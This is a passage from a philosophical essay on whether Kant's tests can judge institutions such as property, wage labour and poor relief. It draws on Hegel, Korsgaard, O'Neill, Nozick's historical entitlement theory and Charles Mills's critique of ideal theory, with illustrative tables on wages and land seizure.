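Whether workers have acceptable alternatives depends partly on how strongly employers compete for them. Suppose a worker adds £100 a day to a firm's revenue. In the textbook model, an employer with some power over wages maximises his profit by paying her £100 × e/(1 + e), where e is the percentage by which his workforce would grow if he raised pay by 1 per cent.

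| e | Daily pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | £50 |
| 4 | £80 |
| 19 | £95 |

Economists can estimate e from how many people leave or apply when one firm changes its pay. A low figure would support Hermann Cohen's complaint that private property takes from workers part of what they produce. A high figure would support Mises, but only about pay. A worker who earns £95 may still have no say in how she works, and the estimate does not settle whether the firm's owner is entitled to the income from its machines. It would also help to know how long people could live on their savings while they looked for another job.

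Evidence about the past is harder to interpret. Mises complained that the Kantian socialists saw people in want but never asked whether private property or attempts to restrict it had caused their poverty. Economists had argued about these causes for more than a century. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to keep doubling while food production grows only by steady additions, so shortages arise naturally. Marx replied in *Capital* that longer working days, machinery, and the exploitation of women and children had created the surplus of workers. According to Widmer, Marx pointed out that when costs rose in Britain between 1797 and 1815, employers protected their profits by making people work longer.

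Historians could test these claims by comparing wages, hours, food prices and deaths in districts with different laws. If poverty fell faster where the law limited working hours, that would count against Mises's suspicion that restrictions cause poverty. But the comparison could mislead if legislators restricted hours mainly in places that were already growing rich.

Rudolf Stammler, another member of the Marburg School, thought statistics showed that people's circumstances affected their careers more than their diligence did. If he was right, it would be harder to argue that a worker with few choices has only herself to blame. Hermann Cohen also welcomed statistics, because they could show that supposed laws of nature were really the results of human choices. But he denied that statistics could establish what was wrong with those choices, and he was surely right about that.

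His last premise, about worker ownership, needs evidence from firms that workers own. Many countries already allow such firms, but only a small share of people work in them. If banks refuse to lend to them, the law may need to do more than permit them. If most workers prefer a steady wage to sharing the risk of failure, the case for a general change of ownership is weaker. A researcher could compare pay, injuries and job security in cooperatives and conventional firms, but people who choose to join a cooperative may differ from those who don't. A cooperative that competes with conventional firms may also have to cut pay or lengthen hours to survive.

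The poor record of centrally planned economies in the twentieth century supports Mises's wider attack on socialism, because he argued that planners could not calculate costs without market prices for factories and materials. It is weaker evidence against Hermann Cohen's proposal for worker-owned cooperatives, because they can buy and sell at market prices.

### Gerald Cohen on facts and principles

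Both arguments combine moral principles with claims about how economies work. In "Facts and Principles" (2003), Gerald Cohen considers whether the moral principles themselves could depend on such claims. According to Bertram's *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), Cohen argues that anyone who bases moral commitments on principles must hold some principles that do not depend on how the world happens to be.

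Suppose someone believes that workers should own their firms because hired workers cannot risk disobeying their employers. Gerald Cohen would ask why this fact supports her principle. She might answer that nobody should have to live at another person's command. If every worker could find a better job tomorrow, she might give up the principle about ownership, but she would keep this deeper one. If she bases the deeper principle on a further fact, Cohen can ask the same question again. He thinks the chain must end, because nobody has infinitely many reasons, and that it can end only in a principle that rests on no facts.

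Gerald Cohen criticized constructivism, the view that principles are justified if they result from a suitable procedure of reasoning. Rawls's original position is such a procedure, and the parties in it use general facts about economics and psychology. If Cohen is right, the principles they choose cannot be the most basic ones, because some other principle must explain why those facts matter.

A basic principle can still mention facts. Pogge distinguishes facts that appear in a principle's content from facts that must be true for the principle to apply. The principle "If people need wages to survive, the law must let them refuse dangerous work" mentions a fact about wages, but someone could hold it even in a country of self-sufficient farmers, where nobody needs wages. Pogge thinks Gerald Cohen would probably accept basic principles like this.

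Daniel Kofman, in *How Insensitive* (2012), objects that making a principle independent of facts in this way is easy and explains nothing. If a fact F supports a principle P, anyone can write "if F, then P", but this only repeats the claim that F supports P. The objection does not seem to affect the worker's answer that nobody should live at another's command, because that answer gives a more general reason. But it is a good reason not to count every conditional statement as a deeper principle.

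Ronzoni and Valentini (2008) offer a more direct constructivist reply in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*. They argue that Gerald Cohen's thesis concerns how principles are logically related, while constructivism concerns how to justify them. Constructivists do not assume that there are moral facts to discover, so they look for principles that people can justify through reasoning in the world they live in. A chain of principles may well end in one that mentions no facts, but this does not show that anyone is justified in believing that principle. To refute constructivism, Cohen would have to take a position on whether objective moral facts exist, which he wanted to avoid.

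Ronzoni and Valentini seem right that the logical argument cannot settle how to justify the last principle in the chain. Gerald Cohen's argument is still useful for judging institutions, because it encourages people to separate what they value from what they believe about the economy. Someone can be certain that nobody should treat workers merely as means but unsure whether wage labour involves doing so. Constructivists can accept this. They disagree with Cohen about whether evidence could ever change the basic principle, but agree that it can change the verdict on a policy.

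### The bill to end poor relief

The verdict of this step depends on facts about the labour market. Relief lets people refuse a job on degrading terms without going hungry. If the repeal would leave many of them with no acceptable alternative, the humanity formula counts against the repeal. If competition between employers, together with savings and charity, would still give nearly everyone a decent choice, this objection is much weaker. The objection does not apply to destitute people who cannot work, so their claim to relief must rest on other arguments.

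## When the test assumes the institution it is judging

Hermann Cohen and Mises disagreed about what wage labour does to workers, and better evidence could settle much of their dispute. Evidence would not resolve an older objection to Kant's test, which philosophers call the empty formalism objection. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) argued that applying the universal law formula to theft yields a contradiction only because the person applying it already assumes that there should be property. If he was right, nobody can use the formula to show that property, or any other institution, is just.

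### The deposit that nobody can prove

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. He asks whether there could be a law that everyone may deny a deposit nobody can prove was made. Kant answers that such a law would destroy itself, because there would be no deposits. He thinks the most ordinary mind can see this without instruction.

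Kant's argument is less obvious than he suggests. The man already has the money, and he would still have it if everyone else became dishonest tomorrow. But a law of nature would always have held. If people had always denied whatever they could safely deny, the dead man would never have handed over his money without a receipt. Freyenhagen (2011) notes in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?* that this may rule out only unrecorded deposits. Banks that issue receipts could carry on as before, but the man's plan requires a deposit without a receipt.

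Hegel, in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* (1803), asked what contradiction there would be if nobody made deposits. If there is property, we can reason that property is property, so anyone holding a deposit must return it. If there is none, we can reason equally well that "non-property is non-property", so nobody may claim anything as their own. Both statements are tautologies. The question is whether there should be property at all, and Hegel thought people had to answer it before they could learn anything from Kant's test.

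Hegel also turned one of Kant's jokes against him. Kant had mocked people who look to logic for a general test of truth that ignores what a claim is about, comparing them to one man milking a billy goat while another holds a sieve underneath. Hegel thought Kant was doing the same thing when he removed all content from practical reason and then looked to it for a test of what is right.

Hegel repeated the argument in section 135 of *Philosophy of Right* (1821). He wrote that the absence of property is no more contradictory than the absence of a particular nation or family, or the death of the whole human race. A person who already accepts that property and human life should exist does contradict himself if he steals or kills, but "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something". Hegel still praised Kant for basing duty on the will's power to determine itself, and said the rule of acting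 on universal principles would be admirable "if we already had determinate principles of conduct". He thought people found those principles in what he called ethical life, the customs and duties of the family, the economy and the state.

### What the objection includes

Freyenhagen finds three claims in section 135: that nobody can derive a set of duties from consistency alone, that consistency cannot show whether a proposed duty is a real one, and that immoral conduct can pass the test.

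Kantians can partly accept that consistency alone does not produce a set of duties. Kant himself held that applying the moral law to human beings requires some knowledge of them. He argues that humanity is an end for every rational being, adds general facts, such as that people are vulnerable and need one another's help, and derives duties such as respecting and helping others. Hegelians reply that such duties are too general to guide anyone. As Freyenhagen points out, what the duty to help requires depends on whether the state already taxes people to support the needy. If it does, a person may have done enough by paying the tax, or she may owe charity as well. Kantians say that the duty stays the same and only its application changes. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding how much to give, but a legislator has to decide whether the state should have such a tax.

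The claim that immoral conduct can pass the test goes back to Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He suggests that the man with the deposit could stop regarding it as someone else's. People change their view of who owns a thing whenever they give it away, and nobody accuses them of contradiction. A Kantian can reply that this man changes his view because he wants the money, so his real maxim is to redescribe things whenever it suits him, and that maxim would fail. Freyenhagen objects that someone who sincerely believed the money had become his would pass the test, though the heirs should still get their money. This is a fair objection to the universal law formula, but it has less force against Kant's principle for law, which ignores motives, so a court can order the man to hand over the money even if he believes it is his.

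The remaining claim, that consistency cannot show whether a proposed duty is a real one, matters most for judging institutions. Respecting property, for example, is a duty only if there ought to be property. Kantians have answered the claim in several ways.

### Wanting the institution one abuses

Korsgaard answers Hegel with the argument she uses against the lying borrower. A society without deposits is consistent, but the man in Kant's example plans to get rich from a deposit, so he wants there to be deposits. Kant does not have to assume that everyone wants them.

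She is right about him. A referee can penalise a player for cheating without first proving that the game is worth playing. Likewise, we can call the man unfair without knowing whether a society is better off with deposits.

Korsgaard's reply does not work against someone who rejects the institution. Suppose a homeless woman moves into an investor's empty house because she needs shelter. She thinks nobody should own a house they don't live in, and she doesn't want to own this one. If everyone who needed shelter did the same, investors would probably stop buying houses to leave empty, but she would still have somewhere to live. Her purpose would fail only if people also stopped building and repairing houses, which depends on who pays for the work. On Korsgaard's reading, then, the woman's maxim need not contain a contradiction. Korsgaard allows that a suicidal person can will away the instinct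 for self-preservation, so a person who wants no private property can presumably will that away too.

Ellmers, in *Kant, Korsgaard and the animals*, also argues that Korsgaard underestimates the problems of the universal law formula. Freyenhagen objects that judging conduct separately from the institution creates moral blind spots, since breaking an institution's rules is not always wrong. His example is the segregated buses of the American South, where the law reserved the front seats for white passengers. Jackie Robinson in the 1940s and Rosa Parks in the 1950s defied such rules. If their maxim was always to sit at the front, it fails as a universal law, because there are not enough front seats for everyone.

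The example is weaker than it looks because the maxim would also fail on a bus without segregation, so its failure does not depend on the unjust rule. Parks more plausibly acted on the maxim of keeping her seat whatever the law said about race, and every passenger could do that. Freyenhagen expects this kind of reply and objects that Kantians need a way to choose the right description of an action without relying on moral views they already hold. But they can reach this description by leaving out whatever made no difference to her decision.

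A clerk in a slave society who forges travel passes so that slaves can escape would be a harder case for Korsgaard. If everyone who wanted to free slaves did this, patrols would stop believing the passes, and the forgeries would fail as false promises do. Yet few people today would say the clerk did wrong. Korsgaard could reply, as she does about helping the poor, that the clerk's real purpose is to free people, and that the collapse of the pass system might achieve this. But the patrols might instead arrest every black traveller they met. The verdict on the clerk would then depend on how the patrols reacted, although the obvious reason to approve of the forgery is that slavery is unjust.

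### Maxims from an existing society

Onora O'Neill's reply begins with maxims. In *Consistency in action* (1985), she contrasts Kant's test with Singer's generalisation argument, Hare's theory, the golden rule and rule utilitarianism, which all make the right answer depend in some way on what people want or prefer. Kant's test is whether everyone could have the same intention as the agent. That intention already has content, because the agent formed it in a society with particular banks, jobs and families. Kant therefore needs only a way to reject some of the maxims that people already have, rather than a way to produce duties out of nothing, as Hegel seems to demand.

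A test that assumes a society's institutions can sometimes condemn one of them. O'Neill considers the maxim of becoming a slaveholder. If everyone became one, everyone would have property rights. But under the law of slavery, which the argument takes as given, slaves have no property rights, so there would be no slaves and no slaveholders. Not everyone could therefore act as slaveholders do.

O'Neill's argument does not condemn every unequal role. A hairdresser can work for a salon and also employ a cleaner, because having an employer does not prevent her from being one. But the argument's verdict on slavery then depends on what the law allows slaves to own. In ancient Rome, some slaves had other slaves under them. If a society gave slaves full legal ownership of other slaves, the argument would no longer apply, though slavery there would be just as wrong. The humanity formula better explains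 why it would be wrong.

Barbara Herman goes further towards Hegel. According to Freyenhagen, she accepts in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people need to learn "rules of moral salience" before they can use Kant's test. People use these rules to recognise which features of a situation raise a moral question. A borrower who had never learned that deceiving people matters might describe his plan as getting money by saying certain words, and see nothing in it to test. Herman also thinks Kantians need a "middle theory" that explains what respect for persons means in a particular society.

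Freyenhagen thinks this concession gives the Hegelians a narrow win. People learn what is morally important from their upbringing. If their society is unjust, their upbringing may well be faulty, which would make their use of the test faulty too. If their upbringing is sound, he argues, they can criticise their society without a standard from outside it.

This ignores people whose upbringing is partly sound, which probably includes most of us. A child in a segregated town may learn that it is cruel to turn away a tired traveller, and also that black travellers do not count. The humanity formula gives her a reason to question the second lesson using what she understood from the first, since black travellers set their own ends just as white ones do. It would help someone who had never learned to notice cruelty much less.

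Hegelians also have to explain how anyone can criticise a whole society. Freyenhagen quotes Karl Ameriks, who argues that when Hegel condemns ancient slavery, he falls back on Kant's respect for human beings as ends in themselves. If duties came only from a society's own institutions, a Roman would have had little basis for objecting to slavery.

### Kant's argument for property

Kant had already defended property in the *Doctrine of Right* when Hegel published his essay on natural law. He begins with possession. If you snatch an apple from my hand, you wrong me by interfering with my body, whether or not the apple is mine. If I put the apple down and walk away, you wrong me by taking it only if I have a right to it while I am not holding it. Kant sets out to show that people can have such rights.

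Kant argues that people can use things without interfering with anyone else's freedom. A law under which nothing could ever belong to anyone would put those things out of reach, so freedom would be limiting itself for no reason. He concludes that acting on a maxim is contrary to right if the maxim, as a law, would leave things without any possible owner. So he did ask what would follow if the absence of property were a law, the question Hegel accused him of leaving out.

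Kant, however, holds that property is only provisional until people live together under public law. If I claim a field by occupying it first, I impose a duty on everyone else to keep off, and no single person has the authority to bind everyone else.

Korsgaard compares the argument to Mill's view that people need secure possession of certain things to make good use of them. A farmer who sows a field in April, for example, has to know that she will still control it in August.

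This is a good reason for rules about who may use what, and when, but they don't have to be the rules of private property. A village could allot each field for a year. The farmer would be secure until the harvest but could not sell the field, leave it to her children or buy up her neighbours' land. A public library lets people use books that none of them owns. A defender of Kant could rightly object that the farmer would depend on the village council for next year's field, but the landless person in Ripstein's example depends on private owners in the same way. Kant's argument supports secure control over some things but leaves open how much of that control should be private.

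Hegel offers his own defence of property earlier in the same book, *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*. He thinks people need property in order to be free, apart from any needs it satisfies, because freedom must exist in the outside world as well as in the mind. He argues that property should be private because each will belongs to an individual. He considers common property unstable because each member can choose to withdraw his share. He thinks Plato's ideal republic wrongs people by forbidding them to own property, and he approves of states that had dissolved their monasteries.

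This argument has the same gap as Kant's. A farmer could express her will in a common field that she helps to manage, and forming a business with partners is not irrational just because they can dissolve it. Hegel was right to ask for an argument for property, but his own does not show that property must be private.

Hegel also does not think that property rights always take priority. In section 127, he gives a person in extreme danger a right of distress against the property of others. If someone can survive only by stealing bread, he writes, it would be wrong to treat this as ordinary theft, because a person who starves loses all his freedom while the owner loses only one thing. For a similar reason, he approves of letting debtors keep the tools and clothes they need to support themselves.

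### Conformists and commodity owners

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre broadened Hegel's complaint in *A Short History of Ethics* (1966). We can use Kant's test to reject maxims, but it doesn't supply them, and MacIntyre thinks we get them from the morality around us. He also thinks an ingenious person can word almost any maxim so that it passes. In his view, people who learn to ask only whether a rule is consistent, and not what purpose it serves, will find it easy to conform to authority. He grants that nothing could be further from what Kant intended.

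People who apply rules as part of their job face this danger. An official in a welfare office might act on the maxim of following the eligibility rules exactly, in order to treat all claimants alike. Every official could act on this maxim whether the rules were generous or cruel, so the universal law formula gives him no reason to ask who wrote the rules or who goes hungry under them.

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed at his trial that he had tried to live by the categorical imperative. Freyenhagen contrasts him with people who hid Jews because they saw them in danger, without consulting any principle. Eichmann's claim is weak evidence against Kant, since a defendant has every reason to say he acted on principle and the humanity formula plainly condemns what he did. But it illustrates how easily someone can mistake obedience for morality. MacIntyre's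 charge is fairest against people who use the universal law formula alone, and less fair to Kant, who used the general will test to reject hereditary nobility when it was still normal in much of Europe.

The Soviet legal theorist Evgeny Pashukanis thought Kant's ethics reflected the institution of the market. In *The General Theory of Law and Marxism* (1924), he argued that Kant's moral person is an idealised commodity owner, someone with goods to exchange. When a weaver trades cloth for a farmer's grain, each has to treat the other as an owner who is free to refuse. Their parentage does not matter, and neither needs to care what happens to the other afterwards, but they need rules that both can follow while pursuing their own interests. On this view, Kant took the way traders treat one another and made it a law for all rational beings. Pashukanis expected this kind of morality to disappear,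 along with law and the state, once people no longer lived by exchange. He therefore saw little value in the hope of Hermann Cohen and others that Kant's ethics could lead to socialism.

Pashukanis's theory would explain why the universal law formula works so well on loans, promises and deposits, and why the needs of a person with nothing to sell produce only a loose duty. But the origin of an idea does not show whether it is true. Arithmetic is correct even though merchants may have done much to develop it. Some of Kant's duties also make poor rules for traders, such as the duty to help people who can never return the help.

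### Testing the maxim without the institution

A critic can check whether a verdict depends on an institution by applying the test to the same maxim twice, once in a society with the institution and once in a society without it. If the verdict changes, it concerns how people behave within the institution and does not show whether they should have that institution.

To check the verdict on theft, the critic can compare a society of private owners with a village that keeps its tools and grain in a common store. She should avoid the word "steal", because it implies that the thing belongs to someone else. The table applies Korsgaard's practical reading, under which the test is whether the agent's purpose would still succeed if everyone acted on the maxim.

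| Maxim | Under private property | With a common store |
|---|---|---|
| Take things nobody is using, without asking, in order to use them | Fails: owners lock their things away or stop buying them | Passes: people take a spade and bring it back |
| Get more than I need and keep it at home, in order never to run short | Passes: buyers pay, and producers make more | Fails: the store runs out |
| Grab what someone else is using, in order to use it myself | Fails: nobody can use anything for long | Fails: nobody can use anything for long |

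Taking an unused spade without asking is theft under private property, and the maxim fails there because owners would protect themselves. In the village, everyone gets a spade by acting on the same maxim. The first verdict therefore applies to taking things in a society of owners, but it does not justify having owners.

The check does not favour the common store either. Suppose the village has 20 households and 100 sacks of grain, and each household needs 5 sacks for the winter. If every household tried to take 8, they would need 160 sacks. The maxim of hoarding therefore fails, but this does not show that people should keep their grain in common. A shopkeeper may be happy to sell someone 8 sacks, because the payment lets him order more.

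Grabbing what another person is using fails the test in both societies, so the objection to it does not depend on private property. This fits Kant's remark about the apple in my hand and supports Korsgaard's suggestion that stealing is not purely a matter of convention. She finds it hard to imagine any economy that does not guarantee the use of certain things to certain people at certain times, and says that violating those guarantees would be stealing. Even the villagers need to know that nobody will take the spade while they are digging.

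Sometimes the critic can't repeat the test without the institution, because removing the institution also removes the maxim. For example, nobody can break a promise in a society without promises. The test then applies to the person who breaks promises but doesn't settle whether a society should have promises at all. The critic must also decide what would replace the institution, since a locked store with a keeper may give different results from an open barn.

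An institution is not justified just because an action gets the same verdict under it as under other institutions. Grabbing things from other people's hands would also fail as a universal law in a slave society, but this does not justify slavery. To judge whether a society should have private property or a common store, the critic needs a test that applies to whole systems of rules, such as Kant's general will test or Rawls's original position.

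### The bill to end poor relief

Both sides of the debate assume private property and poverty. In a village where everyone could draw what they needed from a common store, there would be no separate relief to abolish. So although the bill passes the test for a contradiction in conception, this does not show that a system which leaves some people destitute is just. This step does not settle whether the repeal is right, but it does count against the argument that relief should end so that people have more opportunity to be generous. Hegel points out that keeping people poor so that others can fulfil their duty to help them would defeat the purpose of that duty.

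## When the test leaves out how present inequalities arose

Kant's general will test and Rawls's original position both concern the rules that people could accept from now on. A law may treat all landowners alike today even though some own their land because their grandparents drove other people off it.

### The estates that Kant left aside

Kant comes close to raising this problem in *Theory and Practice* while explaining who should vote. He mentions the question of how anyone could rightfully have acquired more land than he can cultivate with his own hands, and remarks that military seizure does not count as first acquisition. He also mentions the question of how so many people who might have owned land came to depend on serving someone else to live, but he leaves both questions aside.

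Kant denies the vote to women and to any man who is not his own master. A man is his own master if he lives by selling what belongs to him rather than by letting others make use of him. A wig-maker qualifies because he sells wigs, but barbers, servants, shop assistants and labourers do not, because they sell only their labour. Kant admits that the line is hard to draw. He insists that the people he excludes are still equal as subjects, since the same laws protect them and nobody may inherit a legal privilege over them.

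The history that Kant leaves aside affects who ends up on each side of this line. If a lord drove a peasant's grandfather off his farm, the peasant may now work for the lord as a result, which disqualifies him from voting. Kant notices that a large estate takes the place of many smaller owners and their votes. He responds by giving the large landowner only one vote and by rejecting laws that would stop estates from being sold or divided among heirs. Allowing sale and division might break up some estates in time, but a labourer who cannot save enough to buy a field gains little from being free to buy one. A woman gains even less, because Kant denies her the vote however much land she owns.

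One of Kant's own remarks makes the history hard to leave out. He thinks a person can be content in a low position if he knows that it results from his own lack of ability or effort, or from circumstances for which he cannot blame others, and not from "the irresistible will of any outside party". The peasant cannot know this without knowing how the lord acquired the land.

### Two families and a hundred hectares

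Robert Nozick, the libertarian critic of Rawls, based his theory of justice on history in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasts end-state principles, which judge a distribution by its present shape, such as how equal the shares are, with historical principles, which judge it by how people came to hold what they have. In his theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what they received, by gift or sale for instance, from someone entitled to it. A principle of rectification deals with holdings that arose in other ways.

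Suppose two families, the Ashbys and the Brooks, justly held 50 hectares each until the Ashbys seized 40 from the Brooks. The table compares this history with two others. In the table, the end-state principle is equality, and rectification means giving back what was taken.

| What happened | Ashbys and Brooks now hold | Equality requires | Nozick's theory requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each held 50, and the Ashbys seized 40 | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
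| Each held 50, and the Brooks sold 40 | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 |
| The Ashbys held 20 and the Brooks 80, and the Ashbys seized 40 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |

Equality requires the same distribution after a seizure as after a sale if both lead to the same holdings. If the Brooks originally had 80 hectares, equality would return only 10 of the 40 they lost.

In the original story, each family began with 50 hectares. Suppose parliament passes a law that secures all existing titles and taxes every hectare at £10 a year to pay for courts and police. A legislator might say that under this law every family may keep the land it holds, nobody may take anyone else's land, and all land bears the same tax. It seems that a whole people could agree to this. The Ashbys pay £900 and the Brooks £100, so the burden is proportionate, as Kant required of a war tax.

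But the law also lets the Ashbys keep the 40 hectares they took. The police will remove the Brooks if they try to go back, and the Brooks must pay £100 a year towards the police. Free and equal people in the Brooks' position could not agree to this. The law forbids taking land by force but makes an exception for the family that has already done so. Once the description includes the seizure, the law fails the general will test.

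The Ashbys could object that no title would be safe if every old wrong counted. They have a point, since a people could agree to a time limit on claims so that buyers can be sure of owning what they buy. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant lets someone who has long held a thing honestly keep it if an earlier owner gave no sign of still claiming it. But that rule does not help a family that knows it took the land by force, and it is unfair to count the Brooks' silence against them if the courts refused to hear their claim.

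Nozick's theory protects existing owners less than its reputation suggests. Under it, someone who pays a fair price for a field gets a just title only if the seller had one. Nozick accepted that past injustices might be great enough to temporarily require a more extensive state than he otherwise allowed. He also suggested that where nobody can trace the history, something like Rawls's difference principle might serve as a rough rule, because the victims of past injustice and their descendants are probably among the worst off.

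### Leaving out facts and assuming false ones

In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, O'Neill (1989) argues that abstraction, which people often complain about in theories of justice, is unavoidable and usually harmless. All language leaves things out, and physicists and accountants leave out a great deal. Reasoning is abstract when it does not depend on whether some feature is present, and idealised when it depends on a feature that the people or societies in question lack. A tax rule that never mentions sex is merely abstract, but one that works only if husbands and wives share all their income is idealised and will go wrong in every household where they don't.

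The legislator who describes the land law without mentioning the seizure may be abstracting from the past or assuming something false about it. She is only abstracting if she concludes that the tax rate is the same for every hectare, since that is true regardless of how the land was acquired. But if she concludes that the law gives each family what belongs to it, she has falsely assumed that the land changed hands justly.

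O'Neill finds idealisations throughout modern theories of justice. Many of these theories assume people who are well informed, calculate consistently and do not depend on one another. No human being is like this, although she allows that some may come close when shopping or gambling. The assumption most harms the people it describes least accurately. O'Neill is thinking especially of poor women in poor countries, who raise children, grow crops, depend on men and distant markets, and have dependants of their own. A theory designed for independent people wrongly makes these women look deficient.

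O'Neill's example from Rawls is his suggestion that the parties in the original position are heads of families, which he made so that they would care about the next generation. She objects that this assumes some form of family is just and that one member can fairly represent the others. Whether families treat women justly is one of the questions a theory of justice should answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* defends Rawls by noting that the parties do not know their own sex. Rawls later wrote that a wife who brings up children should have a legal claim to half of what her husband earns while they are married. In the revised edition of his book, he also offered a different way to protect future generations, by assuming that all earlier generations had followed the principles the parties choose. This answers O'Neill's complaint about heads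 of families but introduces another false assumption. If the parties applied it to land as well as to savings, they would have to suppose that nobody had ever robbed the Brooks.

O'Neill recommends justifying abstract principles that apply to everyone, then paying close attention to the facts when applying them. She does not want to build everyone's circumstances into the principles themselves, because she argues that theories that start from a community's own traditions tend to endorse whatever those traditions do to women and foreigners. According to Marey (2021), in *On Onora O'Neill's Critique of Rawls, and on Rawls' non-Kantianism*, O'Neill also requires that the people actually affected be able to accept or refuse the principles, given their particular vulnerabilities. In the land case, "nobody may keep what they took by force" is abstract enough to bind everyone, but a judge can apply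 it only if she knows about the seizure.

### A theory for a society without racial domination

The philosopher Charles Mills used O'Neill's distinction to argue that political philosophers had made racial injustice almost invisible. In *Black Rights/White Wrongs*, Mills (2017) compares ideal theory, which begins by describing a perfectly just society, to the physics of a frictionless plane. A physicist can start from the frictionless plane and make a small correction if the real surface is smooth and coated with Teflon, but she has to study the surface itself if it is cracked and covered in Velcro. Mills thinks societies built on slavery and conquest are like the Velcro surface, and that philosophers have treated them as though ideal theory needed only a small correction to fit them.

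Marey reports that, according to Mills, ideal theorists tend to say nothing about oppression. They also tend to assume that families and legal systems work as they should, that people see their own society clearly, and that everyone obeys the principles of justice (strict compliance).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls assumed strict compliance because the parties must be able to rely on one another to keep the agreement. The assumption also excludes principles that are reasonable to follow only when other people follow different ones, which is close to Kant's idea of a universal law. But it means the parties choose principles for a society without thieves, so they have no occasion to decide what a thief's heirs owe to the heirs of his victims.

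The encyclopedia replies to Mills that nobody can recognise an injustice without knowing what justice requires. On this view, ideal theory supplies the standard, injustices are departures from it, and a later, non-ideal part of the theory covers how to repair them. Mills must also rely on universal principles, or he could not say that slavery was wrong.

This reply is right about universal principles, and Mills never rejected them. It is less convincing about measuring injustice by the distance from an ideal society. Suppose the Ashbys and the Brooks live under perfectly fair laws on property, taxes and schooling. Comparing those laws with the ideal would reveal no fault, whether the Ashbys had bought the 40 hectares or stolen them. To find the injustice, someone has to look at the past as well as the present rules.

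The philosopher Tommie Shelby thinks that Rawls's theory contains much of what is needed for racial justice. Rawls requires fair equality of opportunity, which means that equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. If past racial oppression has left black families poorer, a government that met this requirement would remove the disadvantage their children inherit. Mills objected that Rawls designed the principle for a society with no such past, and that it turns a racial injustice into an economic one. Shelby denies both charges. In a passage quoted in Basevich's *The Category of Moral Personhood*, he also complains that Mills spends his time "telling us how not to derive principles of racial justice" and offers none of his own.

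Under Shelby's proposal, the Brooks' children would get good schools and a fair chance at every career, which might be worth more to them than a field. But a child whose grandfather had gambled away the family farm would get the same, and the Ashbys would keep the 40 hectares. Mills has the better argument if the Brooks are owed their land as well as a fair start. Shelby's approach has a practical advantage where the records are lost, because a poor child can claim a decent school without proving who robbed her ancestors.

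### Turning Kant's ideal into a principle of repair

In *Black Radical Kantianism*, Mills (2017) proposes "a Kantianism informed by the black experience in modernity". He keeps Kant's respect for persons and his ideal of a state governed by right, but argues that these ideals have to work differently in a society that has never treated everyone as a person.

Kant was one of the first theorists of race, and he ranked the races with white people at the top. Mills thinks Kant saw women and people of colour as "sub-persons" without the full moral standing that Kant's principles describe. He thinks modern readers hide the effects of this exclusion when they simply take "person" to include everybody. He prefers to begin with a society divided into persons and sub-persons and ask what respect requires there. His model is the work of feminists such as Carol Hay, who argues that a woman's duty to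 respect herself may require her to resist everyday sexism.

Mills sees a particular danger for white people in the universal law formula. A white person may sincerely ask whether everyone could live by a rule while picturing only people like himself, and then believe he has passed Kant's test when he has universalised the rule for only one race. Mills also sets limits for the oppressed. He rejects the slogan "by any means necessary" because people who deny respect to others are still owed respect.

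In politics, Mills begins with what he calls the *Rassenstaat*, or racial state, and asks what would turn it into Kant's *Rechtsstaat*, a state governed by right. He argues that a society based on white supremacy has been a coercive venture for the advantage of white people, not the cooperative venture for mutual advantage that Rawls described, so justice there has to begin with correcting past wrongs. Rawls had called compensatory justice a pressing and urgent matter, but Mills complains that neither Rawls nor his followers addressed it. He notes that the 2014 *Companion to Rawls* gives race about a page and a half out of nearly 600.

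Liberal Currents' *The Butcher, the Brewer, the Baker…and the Black Radical* reproduces the programme at the end of Mills's 2017 book, which includes adapting Rawls for corrective justice. One obvious adaptation is to tell the parties behind the veil of ignorance that a seizure has taken place, but not which family they belong to. If the families now hold 90 and 10 hectares, each party would fear being a Brook and would want the land returned. This is partly because returning it happens to produce equal shares. If the Brooks had originally held 80 of the 100 hectares, cautious parties would prefer a 50–50 split, since returning the land would leave the other family with only 20. Self-interested parties can therefore know all about the past and still have no reason to put it right. They would need a further reason, for example that nobody could willingly support a system under which they might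 be robbed and the thieves allowed to keep the proceeds.

Basevich thinks it unfair to say that Mills has no principles, because he bases his criticism on the moral equality of persons. But she argues that moral equality is too weak a principle to justify everything he wants. Hoping to persuade conservatives as well, Mills tried to justify reparations for slavery with little more than formal equality of opportunity, which gives everyone the same legal right to compete for good positions. Basevich doubts that a principle so close to non-interference can support a large transfer of wealth.

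### What the freed slaves asked for

In *What is a black radical Kantianism without Du Bois?*, Basevich (2023) looks for a stronger standard in the history of Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War when the freed slaves first became citizens. She draws on *Black Reconstruction* (1935) by the black historian and sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. The freed slaves wanted schools, tools and land as well as the vote. Du Bois thought a 40-acre farm for each family could have been the basis of a real democracy. Without land, most freed slaves had to work for white owners, and Du Bois called this a second slavery.

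Basevich derives from this history the standard that a just state must secure both political rights and access to productive assets, such as land or a share in control of a firm. Kant saw that the two belong together, but he gave the vote only to men who could support themselves from what they owned, and so excluded labourers. Basevich argues instead that the state should make sure labourers have both the vote and economic independence. A 40-acre farm would not provide that independence in an industrial economy, where people cannot usefully divide assets such as railways into private holdings, so Du Bois came to favour cooperative control of production.

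Basevich also argues that asking what people could possibly consent to teaches a legislator little unless he knows how laws have affected actual people. A well-meaning legislator in 1865 might have imagined that freedom meant the right to sign a labour contract, but the freed slaves knew from experience that this right would not be enough. Others defend Kant and Rawls by saying that anyone applying their principles can simply add better facts. Basevich replies that the principle of right is too indefinite to apply until people have worked out what counts as a violation of freedom, and that excluded groups must take part in working it out.

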